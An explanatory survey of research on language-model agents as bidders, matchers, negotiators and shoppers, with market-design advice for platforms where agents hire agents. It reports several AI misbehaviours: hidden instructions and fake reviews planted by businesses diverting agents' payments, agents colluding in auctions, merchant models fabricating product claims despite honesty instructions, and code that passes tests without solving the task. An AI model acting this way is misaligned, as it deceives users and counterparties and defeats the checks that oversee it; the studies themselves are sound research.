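In a strategy-proof auction, truthful bidding is an agent's best choice, but an agent that misunderstands the rules may still bid untruthfully. To find out how often this happens, researchers give language models a value or a ranking, tell them to do as well as they can, and record their choices. Because the researchers choose the preferences, they can measure mistakes exactly, which is difficult when an agent has to infer its user's preferences from a conversation.

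### Sealed bids and rising clocks

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in seven auction formats. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against one another and could not learn from earlier auctions. In theory, bidders should bid two thirds of their value in a first-price auction with three bidders, and their full value in a second-price or clock auction. The table shows how far the average bid was from the theoretical one, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are estimates from published summaries of laboratory experiments.

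| Format | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Clock, rivals' exits visible | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – |
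| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

A dash marks eight or fewer usable bids. Bidders' values were related in the clock auctions, so the third row is the fair comparison for those auctions. The common-value rows use a different benchmark and can be compared only with each other.

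GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which date from 2024 and early 2025, made much larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. But in second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid below their values, while people mostly bid above theirs.

A second experiment, reported in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), suggests why. Each bidder wrote a short plan before bidding. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 60% to 68% of cases, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Its bids averaged 82%, 88% and 88% of its value, respectively, although theory prescribes 67%, 100% and 200%. It followed roughly the same rule of thumb in all three auctions, so it bid too high in the first-price auction and too low in the other two.

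Clock auctions, which are obviously strategy-proof, greatly reduced these errors. Zhu and colleagues tested the same three models and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, with values between $0 and $49. In sealed second-price auctions, the models bid between $0.50 and $5.30 below their values on average. In clock auctions, they quit between $0.10 and $1.20 below them. Gemma's average gap shrank the most, from $5.30 to $0.30. The clock did not show when rivals quit, so the bidders did better without extra information about their rivals.

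The clock changes several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from obvious strategy-proofness itself. Zhu and colleagues got part of the gain by adding text to the sealed auction. One text described the two possible outcomes, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, and explained that a bid decides only which of them happens. This cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter reminder that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, cut it to $1.95. The evidence for both effects is weaker after a correction for the 20 texts they tried. Asking bidders to think about what their rivals would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

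### Newer models in the same auctions

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the ordinary sealed auction, the models' bids differed from their values by an average of only $0.03, so a clock or a better explanation could barely improve the bidding.

But one rewording, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids and did not mention the second-highest bid, caused new errors. This is the menu form of the auction, and a similar description had no reliable effect on people in an earlier experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by an average of $8.70. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

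The clock format also caused problems. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so there were no clock bids to analyse. Claude Sonnet 5's bids in clock auctions missed its value by $0.49, about one step of the clock, under one wording and by $2.12 under another. For models like these, a platform might still choose a clock auction because the format is credible, but it should not expect better bids.

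Newer models also do less well when the best bid is harder to work out. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its worth. The highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most, and so may lose money by winning, a problem economists call the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it, but was off by 30% in the first-price version of this auction and 15% in the second-price version, though each figure rests on only 30 bids. A model that bids almost perfectly in a simple auction may therefore still bid badly when bidders are unsure what the item is worth, as in an auction of a used machine.

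Timing rules also affect how agents bid. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o bid in a simplified version of eBay, where bidders can raise their maximum bid at any time before the auction closes. With a fixed closing time, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in 2 of 30. People similarly bid late more often on eBay, which has a fixed closing time, than in Amazon's early auctions, which did not have one.

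### Matching without money

Schools, hospitals and employers often have to be matched with applicants without prices. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five matching mechanisms using GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each mechanism paired five agents, such as job seekers, with five others, such as companies. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, so profitable lies were as easy as possible to find. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and cover story.

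| Mechanism | How it works | Is honesty a dominant strategy for applicants? | How often applicants were truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 99% to 100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Applicants apply in order of preference; each company holds its best application so far and rejects the rest | Yes | Usually close to 100% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, then rerun without certain applications that displaced someone else but failed in the end | No | Slightly less often than under deferred acceptance |
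| Top trading cycles | Applicants point to their favourite company, companies point to their highest-priority applicant, and any closed loop trades | Yes | Mostly 70% to 90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 |
| Boston mechanism | Companies accept applicants for good in each round | No | Far less often than under the others |

Under the Boston mechanism, an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safer option first can help. The agents identified this strategy, and those that lied about their preferences often got a better match as a result.

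Gemini lied more often under top trading cycles, where honesty is a dominant strategy, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where lying can sometimes help. In the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, lies often left the liar worse off, even when the preferences made a beneficial lie possible. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or had reasoned too cleverly about them. Top trading cycles should always give an efficient result, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse, but because of the misreports it did so less than half the time in some job-market settings.

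The agents were truthful more often than people under deferred acceptance, which guarantees that truthful reporting is an optimal strategy. On two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment, the agents were truthful 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, which lacks that guarantee, the figures were 87% and about 70%. People were therefore truthful more often under the efficiency-adjusted version, unlike the agents.

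Hoshino and colleagues also let agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds. When the researchers paired the agents at random in each round, the final match was stable in at most 60% of trials in any setting. (A match is stable if no applicant and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got.) Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials. Negotiation produced stable matches more often when applicants chose whom to contact. In a few settings it did so almost every time, but the rate depended heavily on the preferences involved.

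The cover story affected how often results were efficient, although it should not have. Averaged over all the market rules, 67% of results were efficient when the story was about schools or nurseries and 60% when it was about jobs. Most of the difference seems to come from GPT-5.2, which lied more often in the job market.

Wording had large effects on older models too. Zhu and colleagues tested the same four older models from their auctions in deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. On average, the models ranked 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding a message that a rejection only redirects an application to the next choice reduced the error rate to 0.2%. Asking the models to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%.

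They also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks students one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite of those remaining. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. These figures do not show whether the questions helped, because a wrong answer to one question is a different kind of error from a wrongly ordered pair in a full ranking.

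### Haggling with other people's agents

Most everyday trade has no mechanism from which an agent can work out its best strategy. In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market in which agents haggled over the belongings of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and made deals on Slack without checking with their users.

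Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
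|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

The median price was only $12, so these differences are sizeable. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The price estimates compare completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

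People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, people rated their deals 4.06 on average with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily have arisen by chance. They had seen the results of all four markets, but not which model produced them. Perhaps they could not spot a bad price, or cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

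In Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. The choice of model mattered more, as it did in Project Swap. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the instructions, and Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that users' prompts affected how well their agents did.

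The traders in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice. A business that sells to strangers has more reason to exploit a weak agent, so the gap between models could be larger in a commercial market.

### Shopping among many businesses

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages some of them and accepts an offer. If the order fails to meet even one of the requirements, the customer gains nothing from it but still has to pay.

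When the platform gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. All the models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, though the stronger ones still beat an agent that bought the requested items at the lowest price and ignored the other requirements.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result does not reflect its best performance. The number of traders stayed the same, so the decline comes from having more options to consider. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

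The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. They chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. Customers lose out when a better offer is still on its way, and businesses have more reason to reply quickly than to cut their prices. This tendency may also explain why long lists hurt, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable offer first.

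Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business.

### Collusion between agents

Agents that bid or bargain well for their own users may do so at the expense of the other side of the market. In a first-price auction, for example, two bidders both gain if neither pushes up the price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, tested pairs of agents in repeated first-price auctions. Each agent could see data from earlier auctions and notes left by a previous copy of itself. One version of the instructions included a reminder that lower bids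 mean lower payments and higher profits, and another included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Neither reminder mentioned cooperating with a rival. Bansal and colleagues cite the work as a demonstration of collusion.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues studied sellers in a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time. To detect collusion, they had GPT-4.1-mini score each seller's reasoning and actions in each round for signs of coordination with other sellers, such as to manipulate prices or restrict supply.

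This method can catch an agent that writes down a plan to collude, but agents' writing doesn't reliably show how they will act. When Zhu and colleagues told bidders to consider the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, with no detectable change in the bids. The text that reduced errors most barely changed the measured language of the plans. Prices can also depart from the competitive level without any plan, as they did with Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents when the loser stopped learning. A platform that wants to detect collusion should therefore read the agents' reasoning and also compare actual prices with what competing sellers would charge.

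### How far the ranking of formats can be trusted

Auction formats rank in much the same order of difficulty for older models as for people. When five formats were compared in pairs, the same format was harder for GPT-4o and for people in eight of the ten pairs. The order did not hold for a stronger model or a weaker one. GPT-5-mini, the stronger model, made such small errors with private values that the order of its results means little, and Llama-3-8B, the weaker one, reversed the human order in the three sealed formats it completed. The advantage of clock auctions over sealed bids is therefore well supported for models of GPT-4o's generation, but it does not carry over to models that already bid their values.

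The case for using a matching mechanism instead of free negotiation is stronger, because Hoshino and colleagues compared the two directly, with the same preferences and two more recent models. Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace show what goes wrong when agents negotiate or shop, but they made no such comparison, so they don't show that an auction would have served the same users better.

Newer models have since overtaken every model in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues' tests of newer models partly repeat the auction experiments, and those models made almost none of the ordinary errors but still made errors caused by unfamiliar wording. Agents may also become less likely to accept the first offer as models improve, or if they are allowed more reasoning than GPT-5 was. The price gap in Project Deal may last longer because it depends on the difference between two agents, not on how good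 either one is. Progress in AI will not close that gap by itself if some users can afford better agents than others.

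## How should one choose the rules for a marketplace of AI agents?

Suppose a platform lets AI agents hire other agents for software tasks. A client agent posts a job, such as fixing a bug, and worker agents offer to do it for a price. A designer can choose the rules by asking five questions in order: what the platform can commit to, what participants can check, what agents can report, how they learn, and what happens after the trade. The order matters because an early answer can rule out a format before the later questions come up. For example, if nobody can check the second price, a second-price auction is of little use even if agents bid well in it.

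Such platforms already exist, including one on the NEAR blockchain that NEAR AI (2026) announced in June. NEAR AI's *Agent Market Skill*, a guide for participating agents, describes the platform's rules as of mid-2026. A client posts a description and a budget, workers bid a price and a delivery time, and the client picks the winner. The payment then stays in escrow until the client accepts the work or a dispute is resolved.

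In a market for work, auctions run in reverse. Under second-price rules, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. In a clock auction, the price falls until only one worker is still willing to do the job.

### Commitments and checks

Escrow commits the client to pay for the current job, but it doesn't commit anyone to ignore the bids later. One job page on the market, NEAR AI's *Documentation*, lists a request for a tutorial series and shows 17 bids with their amounts. A worker that has publicly offered to do a job for 0.60 may struggle to charge 1.00 for the next one. Like the buyer in the rental example, it has a reason to hide its type from the start, here by bidding high. The platform could hide old bids from clients but would still have them. If it cannot promise to ignore them, it should avoid collecting anything more revealing, such as workers' costs.

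Pay-as-bid rules make the payment easy to check because the winner is owed the amount it bid. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for job escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, adds a check on the bid itself. In its example, workers sign their bids, the client chooses one after a deadline, and the escrow contract goes ahead only if the signature and price match, so the client can't invent a worker's bid. But a losing worker can't check whether the client read its bid or chose the lowest one. Crapis and colleagues reason that clients will want the cheapest worker because they are paying.

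The tutorial job shows why workers might doubt this. The client accepted a bid of 1.00, the entire budget, and rejected bids of 0.60 and 0.80 from workers with four and five stars. The job ended in a dispute. The client may have had good reasons based on the proposals that came with the bids, which only clients can read. But workers have less reason to lower their price if they don't know how much that will help them. The platform could publish a scoring rule in advance and have software apply it to the signed bids.

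A deadline is useful because Bansal and colleagues found that agents tend to accept the first offer they get. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a similar remedy in stock markets, where frequent batch auctions treat all orders from a short interval as simultaneous so that traders compete on price instead of speed. The drawback is delay, but a ten-minute wait matters much less for a bug fix than for a share trade.

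### What agents know and how they learn

A scoring rule should account for each worker's chance of success as well as its bid. Suppose a fix is worth 100 to the client, and the escrow pays a worker only if its fix works. A worker that spends 2 on each attempt and succeeds half the time breaks even with a bid of 4, while one that spends 5 and always succeeds breaks even with a bid of 5. The lower bid is worth 0.5 × (100 − 4) = 48 to the client on average, and the higher one is worth 95. The platform should therefore multiply the client's gain from a successful fix by the worker's chance of success. Most models in the MarketBench experiment predicted their own success poorly, so the platform needs to estimate that chance from records of each worker's performance on similar jobs.

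Clients also need a simple way to state what they want. Aldridge points out that an agent can easily report a few weights, such as how much price or speed matters, but not a ranking of hundreds of options. A client could publish these weights with the job, so workers would know how the platform will compare them.

Costs differ from job to job, so a worker that loses one auction may win the next. Learning agents cope better with second-price rules when this happens than when the same agent always loses. But workers built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Aldridge recalls a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders that bid at random, but never at a loss, were almost as efficient as people, and notes that the argument from this result assumes traders' errors are independent. If most workers run one model and it underestimates a job's cost, competition between them will not correct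 the price.

For single jobs, these answers support using sealed pay-as-bid offers with a deadline and a published score. Workers then have to judge how far above their cost to bid. At least one recent model solves the buyer's version of this problem almost perfectly when the item's value to it is known. But the cost of a software task is uncertain, so workers face the winner's curse. Letting them inspect the code before they bid would help.

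For small, standardised services, a posted price is simpler. The crypto exchange OKX uses both approaches. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) reports that builders set prices for their agents' services, and clients pay per call for standard services and through escrow for complex work. According to Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, agents can also bid for jobs that users or other agents post.

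### Six formats compared

The answers to the five questions will differ in other markets. In the table below, "good" means that a format keeps its main guarantee when the problem arises, "fair" means that it keeps it only under conditions that may not hold, and "poor" means that it loses the guarantee or never had one. The first four rows apply to items sold one at a time, and the VCG row applies to bundles.

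| Format | Secret deviation | Reuse of data | Learning agents | Limited computation | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Pay-as-bid | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Ascending clock | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Posted price | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| VCG | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Open negotiation | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

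In second-price and VCG auctions, the platform can secretly invent a rival bid, because the winner's payment depends on bids the winner cannot see. In a pay-as-bid auction, the winner knows what it owes because it pays its own bid, but the platform must announce any reserve price to everyone at once. In a clock auction with the best reserve price, a fake bid risks losing the sale. A posted price is safe if both sides see the same figure. Otherwise, the platform can quote the buyer more than the seller asked for. Open negotiation has no pricing rule to break, but a platform that carries the messages can delay some offers so that others arrive first.

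Sealed second-price and VCG auctions collect bidders' full values, which the platform can reuse. In pay-as-bid auctions, bidders offer less than their values, but a platform that knows how they shade their bids can infer the values. A clock auction reveals the prices at which the losers quit, but not the winner's limit, provided that the winner's agent keeps it private. A buyer's answer to a posted price reveals only whether their value is above that price, though even this can hurt a repeat customer. A platform that hosts negotiations sees every offer and the reasons agents give for it.

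Second-price auctions can go wrong with learning agents when the same bidder always loses, but adding a little randomness fixes this. VCG has the same weakness because it includes the second-price auction as a special case. So does the clock auction if an agent learns when to quit by trial and error, because the agent earns the same by quitting at a given price as by submitting that price as a sealed bid. Pay-as-bid auctions keep their 63% welfare guarantee with no-regret learners, although the seller's revenue can still fall. A fixed posted price gives an agent nothing to manipulate. Open negotiation has no comparable guarantee, and in Project Deal the stronger model got better prices.

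Finding the highest bid or checking a posted price takes almost no computation. VCG requires finding the exact best allocation, which may be impractical. A clock auction requires many rounds of messages, and GPT-5-mini never completed the procedure in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Negotiation leaves agents to compare offers themselves, and in Magentic Marketplace customers did worse as their agents saw more options.

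A bidder with several names gains nothing in a single-item second-price or clock auction, because a second bid can only raise its own price. But the seller may gain by adding a fake bidder. In a sealed pay-as-bid auction, neither gains from fake bids, because other bids don't affect what the winner pays. Extra names don't help a buyer facing a posted price unless the platform limits purchases or offers discounts to new customers. In a negotiation, one party can use several names to simulate competition. False names are a more serious problem in VCG auctions.

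### One bidder with several names

Suppose A values a pair of items at 10 and B values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly in a VCG auction, A wins and pays 8. But if B opens two accounts and each bids 10 for a different item, their combined bid of 20 beats A's 10. The first account pays nothing because the others' winning bids would total 10 without it and still total 10 with it, from the second account's bid. The same is true of the second account, so B gets the pair for free, although A values it more.

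This trick can backfire. If A valued the pair at 15, B's two accounts would pay 5 each, or 10 in total for a pair worth 8 to B. But *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002; journal version 2004) shows that a bidder can gain from a second name without misstating any values. Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival wants only the pair, at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12. Under two names, each bidding 7 for one item, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

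Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of bundles can always choose the best allocation and also make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under one name. The argument takes three steps, shown here with the same numbers:

1. Suppose two separate bidders each value a different item at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. The two bidders should win. Either could have claimed a value just above 5 and still won, so an honest auction can charge each of them no more than about 5.
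2. Now suppose one bidder values each item at 7. It could split into two names and pay about 10 in total, so the auction cannot charge it more than about 10 under one name either.
3. Finally, suppose this bidder values each item at only 5.5. The rival should win, since 12 is more than 11. But the bidder can claim to value each item at 7, win both and pay about 10 for a pair worth 11.

VCG is safe from false names if each additional bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This holds, for example, when a platform sells identical units and each bidder values an extra unit no more than the one before. A platform can also accept a less efficient auction that resists false names. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents one that, in simulations, achieved more total value than always selling everything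 as one package.

False names also change what the revelation principle requires. A bidder's private information includes the names it can use, so bidders in a direct mechanism generally have to report those names as well as their values.

The software platform would face this problem if it used VCG for jobs with several parts. Suppose a client needs two modules. Firm X offers to build both for 10, and building both would cost firm Y 12. If both firms are honest, X wins and receives 12. But Y could enter as two workers, each offering to build one module for nothing. VCG would then pay each worker 10, because if either one were absent, the client would have to hire X for 10. The client would pay 20, and Y would make a profit of 8.

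Such tricks become simpler when agents are easy to copy, because one operator can run hundreds of them, each with its own account and bidding history. An agent can register on NEAR AI's market with a single request and no authentication. It may name another agent as its owner, but it doesn't have to. But for jobs paid in dollars, a human operator must complete an identity check with the payments company Stripe before the agent can bid.

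An identity check takes a person's time and excludes agents whose owners cannot pass it or refuse to take it. It also ties bids to a known person or firm, which makes the bid data more valuable to reuse. Two verified companies may still have the same owner. Charging a deposit for each account is simpler, but it only ties up money unless the platform can detect accounts under false names and keep their deposits. Auctioning jobs one at a time with pay-as-bid rules removes much of the need for identity checks in the auction itself, though reputations still depend on those checks.

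### After the worker delivers

Someone has to decide whether the work is good enough to release the payment, and the rules must cover what happens if nobody decides. Existing rules differ on this. In Moltlaunch, the third market in the table, workers quote prices for tasks.

| Rules | Who judges the work | If nobody reviews it in time |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 (draft) | An evaluator chosen at the start, who may be the client | The client can get a refund |
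| NEAR AI's market | The client, then a dispute resolver | A dispute opens after 24 hours |
| Moltlaunch | The client, then an administrator | The worker gets paid after 24 hours |

An automatic refund lets a client receive the work, stay silent and keep the money. Automatic payment encourages workers to submit poor work and hope that the client doesn't check it. An automatic dispute avoids both problems but requires a trustworthy judge. NEAR AI plans to use an AI agent as the judge. For software, the client and worker could agree on tests in advance. Crapis and colleagues allow the evaluator to be a program, which could release the payment as soon as the code passes the tests. Workers might still write code that passes without solving the problem, so the client should keep some tests hidden.

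Tests cannot check everything a worker says about itself, and platforms often rely on reputation for the rest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested reputation rules in simulated online markets. Language models acted as 30 competing merchants and wrote product listings based on real catalogues. The researchers showed them only some of each product's true features, then checked any added claims against the full record. Under competitive pressure, the four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) fabricated claims at rates of 63% to 80% despite instructions to be honest.

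The platform in the simulation cannot see which claims are false. It sees only complaints, and some of those are mistaken. If a merchant has reputation $r$, between 0 and 1, and a complaint rate of $D$, Yang and colleagues reduce its reputation each round by

$$P(r,D)=c(1+\lambda r)\max(0,D-\tau),$$

where $c$ sets the overall severity. The threshold $\tau$ is about 7.5%, so an honest merchant with a few mistaken complaints loses nothing. With $\lambda$ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation. This offsets the model's assumption that buyers check trusted merchants less and so complain less often about their lies. Reputation also recovers gradually, and merchants with better reputations sell more.

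The researchers ran 30 versions of the market. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the new rule, compared with 89% if the platform removed the threshold, 91% under a fixed penalty for each complaint, and 96% under each of three established reputation methods. It also gave the best overall result with all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, a program also added a note to their instructions telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider recent behaviour. With a lasting reminder, the note cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note added at the same moments had almost no effect. A real platform can impose the penalty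 but may not be able to add notes to a merchant's agent. The comparison of reputation rules used merchants that received these notes, so it doesn't show how well the penalty would work without them.

Merchants could also lie just enough to keep complaints below the threshold. The researchers calculate that a merchant who did this perfectly could mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if the rate of mistaken complaints quadrupled. Models instructed to try this lied too much and lost their reputations. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants and reputations that span several platforms to future work. On the software platform, a worker with a ruined reputation could return under a new name, and rivals could use false accounts to complain about honest workers. The platform could make false complaints more expensive by accepting complaints only from clients that have paid for work.

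### Rules for choosing agents

Users affect a market before any trade by choosing which agents to send. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a separate game. In their example, two users negotiate a contract through agents. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and stronger models increase the total gain. The second user can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens that user's bargaining position.

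| Situation | First user's payoff | Second user's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with no restrictions: cheap models and the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Equilibrium if the platform bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both users would be better off with strong models and no tool, but each gains by switching to a cheap model. Banning the tool raises the total further, though the second user is slightly worse off than with no restrictions.

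Madmon and Tennenholtz also used average results from bargaining experiments between 13 language models. When both users could choose any model, the equilibrium total was about 0.073. Restricting them to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raised the total by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving users vouchers only if both followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%. The expected cost of the vouchers was about 10% of the original total.

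These gains may not carry over to newer models. The restriction is also fragile, because allowing the outdated Gemini model would create another equilibrium with a lower total than no restriction. A platform that sells its own models has a commercial reason to ban others, even if the ban hurts users. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can discourage experimentation and disadvantage some users and suppliers. For the software platform, vouchers for well-tested pairs of agents would be a safer start than a ban, because every model would remain available.

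### What current protocols settle

Aldridge argues that the protocols for agent commerce have standardised access to tools, payment and identity, but do not yet determine who gets a resource when many agents want it. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. With x402, a server replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. Coinbase, which launched x402, reports a volume of nearly $600 million a year, according to Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments*. ERC-8004, a draft standard, gives agents a lasting identity and records feedback about them.

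Payment and identity standards are not fully settled. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, PYMNTS (2026) expects no single protocol to win. Only 26 sites had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers shopping from product search to order tracking, when *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) described it in September. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on common protocols. Identity standards are also incomplete, because a lasting identity does not show whether two agents have the same owner.

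Aldridge is largely right about allocation. The core of ERC-8183 requires the client to name a worker but includes no rule for choosing one. Bidding appears only as an example of an optional add-on, which checks the winning bid but not whether it was the best. OKX says its payment protocol, which handles price quotes, escrow and disputes, will become an implementation of ERC-8183. Individual marketplaces do have allocation rules, but they lack a shared rule that participants can check. NEAR AI's clients can choose among bids or ask the platform for an instant match, and OpenTask, another market where agents hire agents, allows counter-offers.

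Aldridge proposes to fill the gap with a mechanism that matches agents to goods using the feature weights the agents report. It requires no payments, but it is not strategy-proof and may find no acceptable match when agents want the same things. The mechanism is less necessary in the software market, because clients that want the same busy worker can outbid one another.

### Light rules or a bounded market

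*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) can be used to argue for light regulation. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain without cost will reach efficient agreements. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it cheaper to search, negotiate, write contracts and verify identities, which would make more market designs feasible. They also warn of congestion and hidden prices, and consider the net effect on welfare an empirical question. If nobody yet knows which designs work best, strict rules could block useful experiments.

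Even when bargaining is easy, however, agents still have private information. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer's and a seller's possible values overlap, no voluntary mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. So agents will still miss some good deals, even if haggling takes them no effort. Light rules also do little for people outside a trade who are harmed by it.

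In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue for deliberately designed markets with boundaries. Agents can trade too fast for people to intervene, and a crisis among them could spread to the rest of the economy. They compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest partly separating agent markets from other markets, perhaps by giving agents a special currency and overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. They also consider auctions as a way to divide resources fairly, since users with stronger agents may otherwise get better deals.

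A completely sealed market would be useless, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. No single platform can control the boundary either, since agents can trade elsewhere, but it can limit the damage from its own transactions. The software marketplace could cap what an agent spends in a day, delay large withdrawals, and run new code in isolation before a client installs it. It could leave prices and most contract terms to the participants and raise the caps as it learns how often jobs fail.
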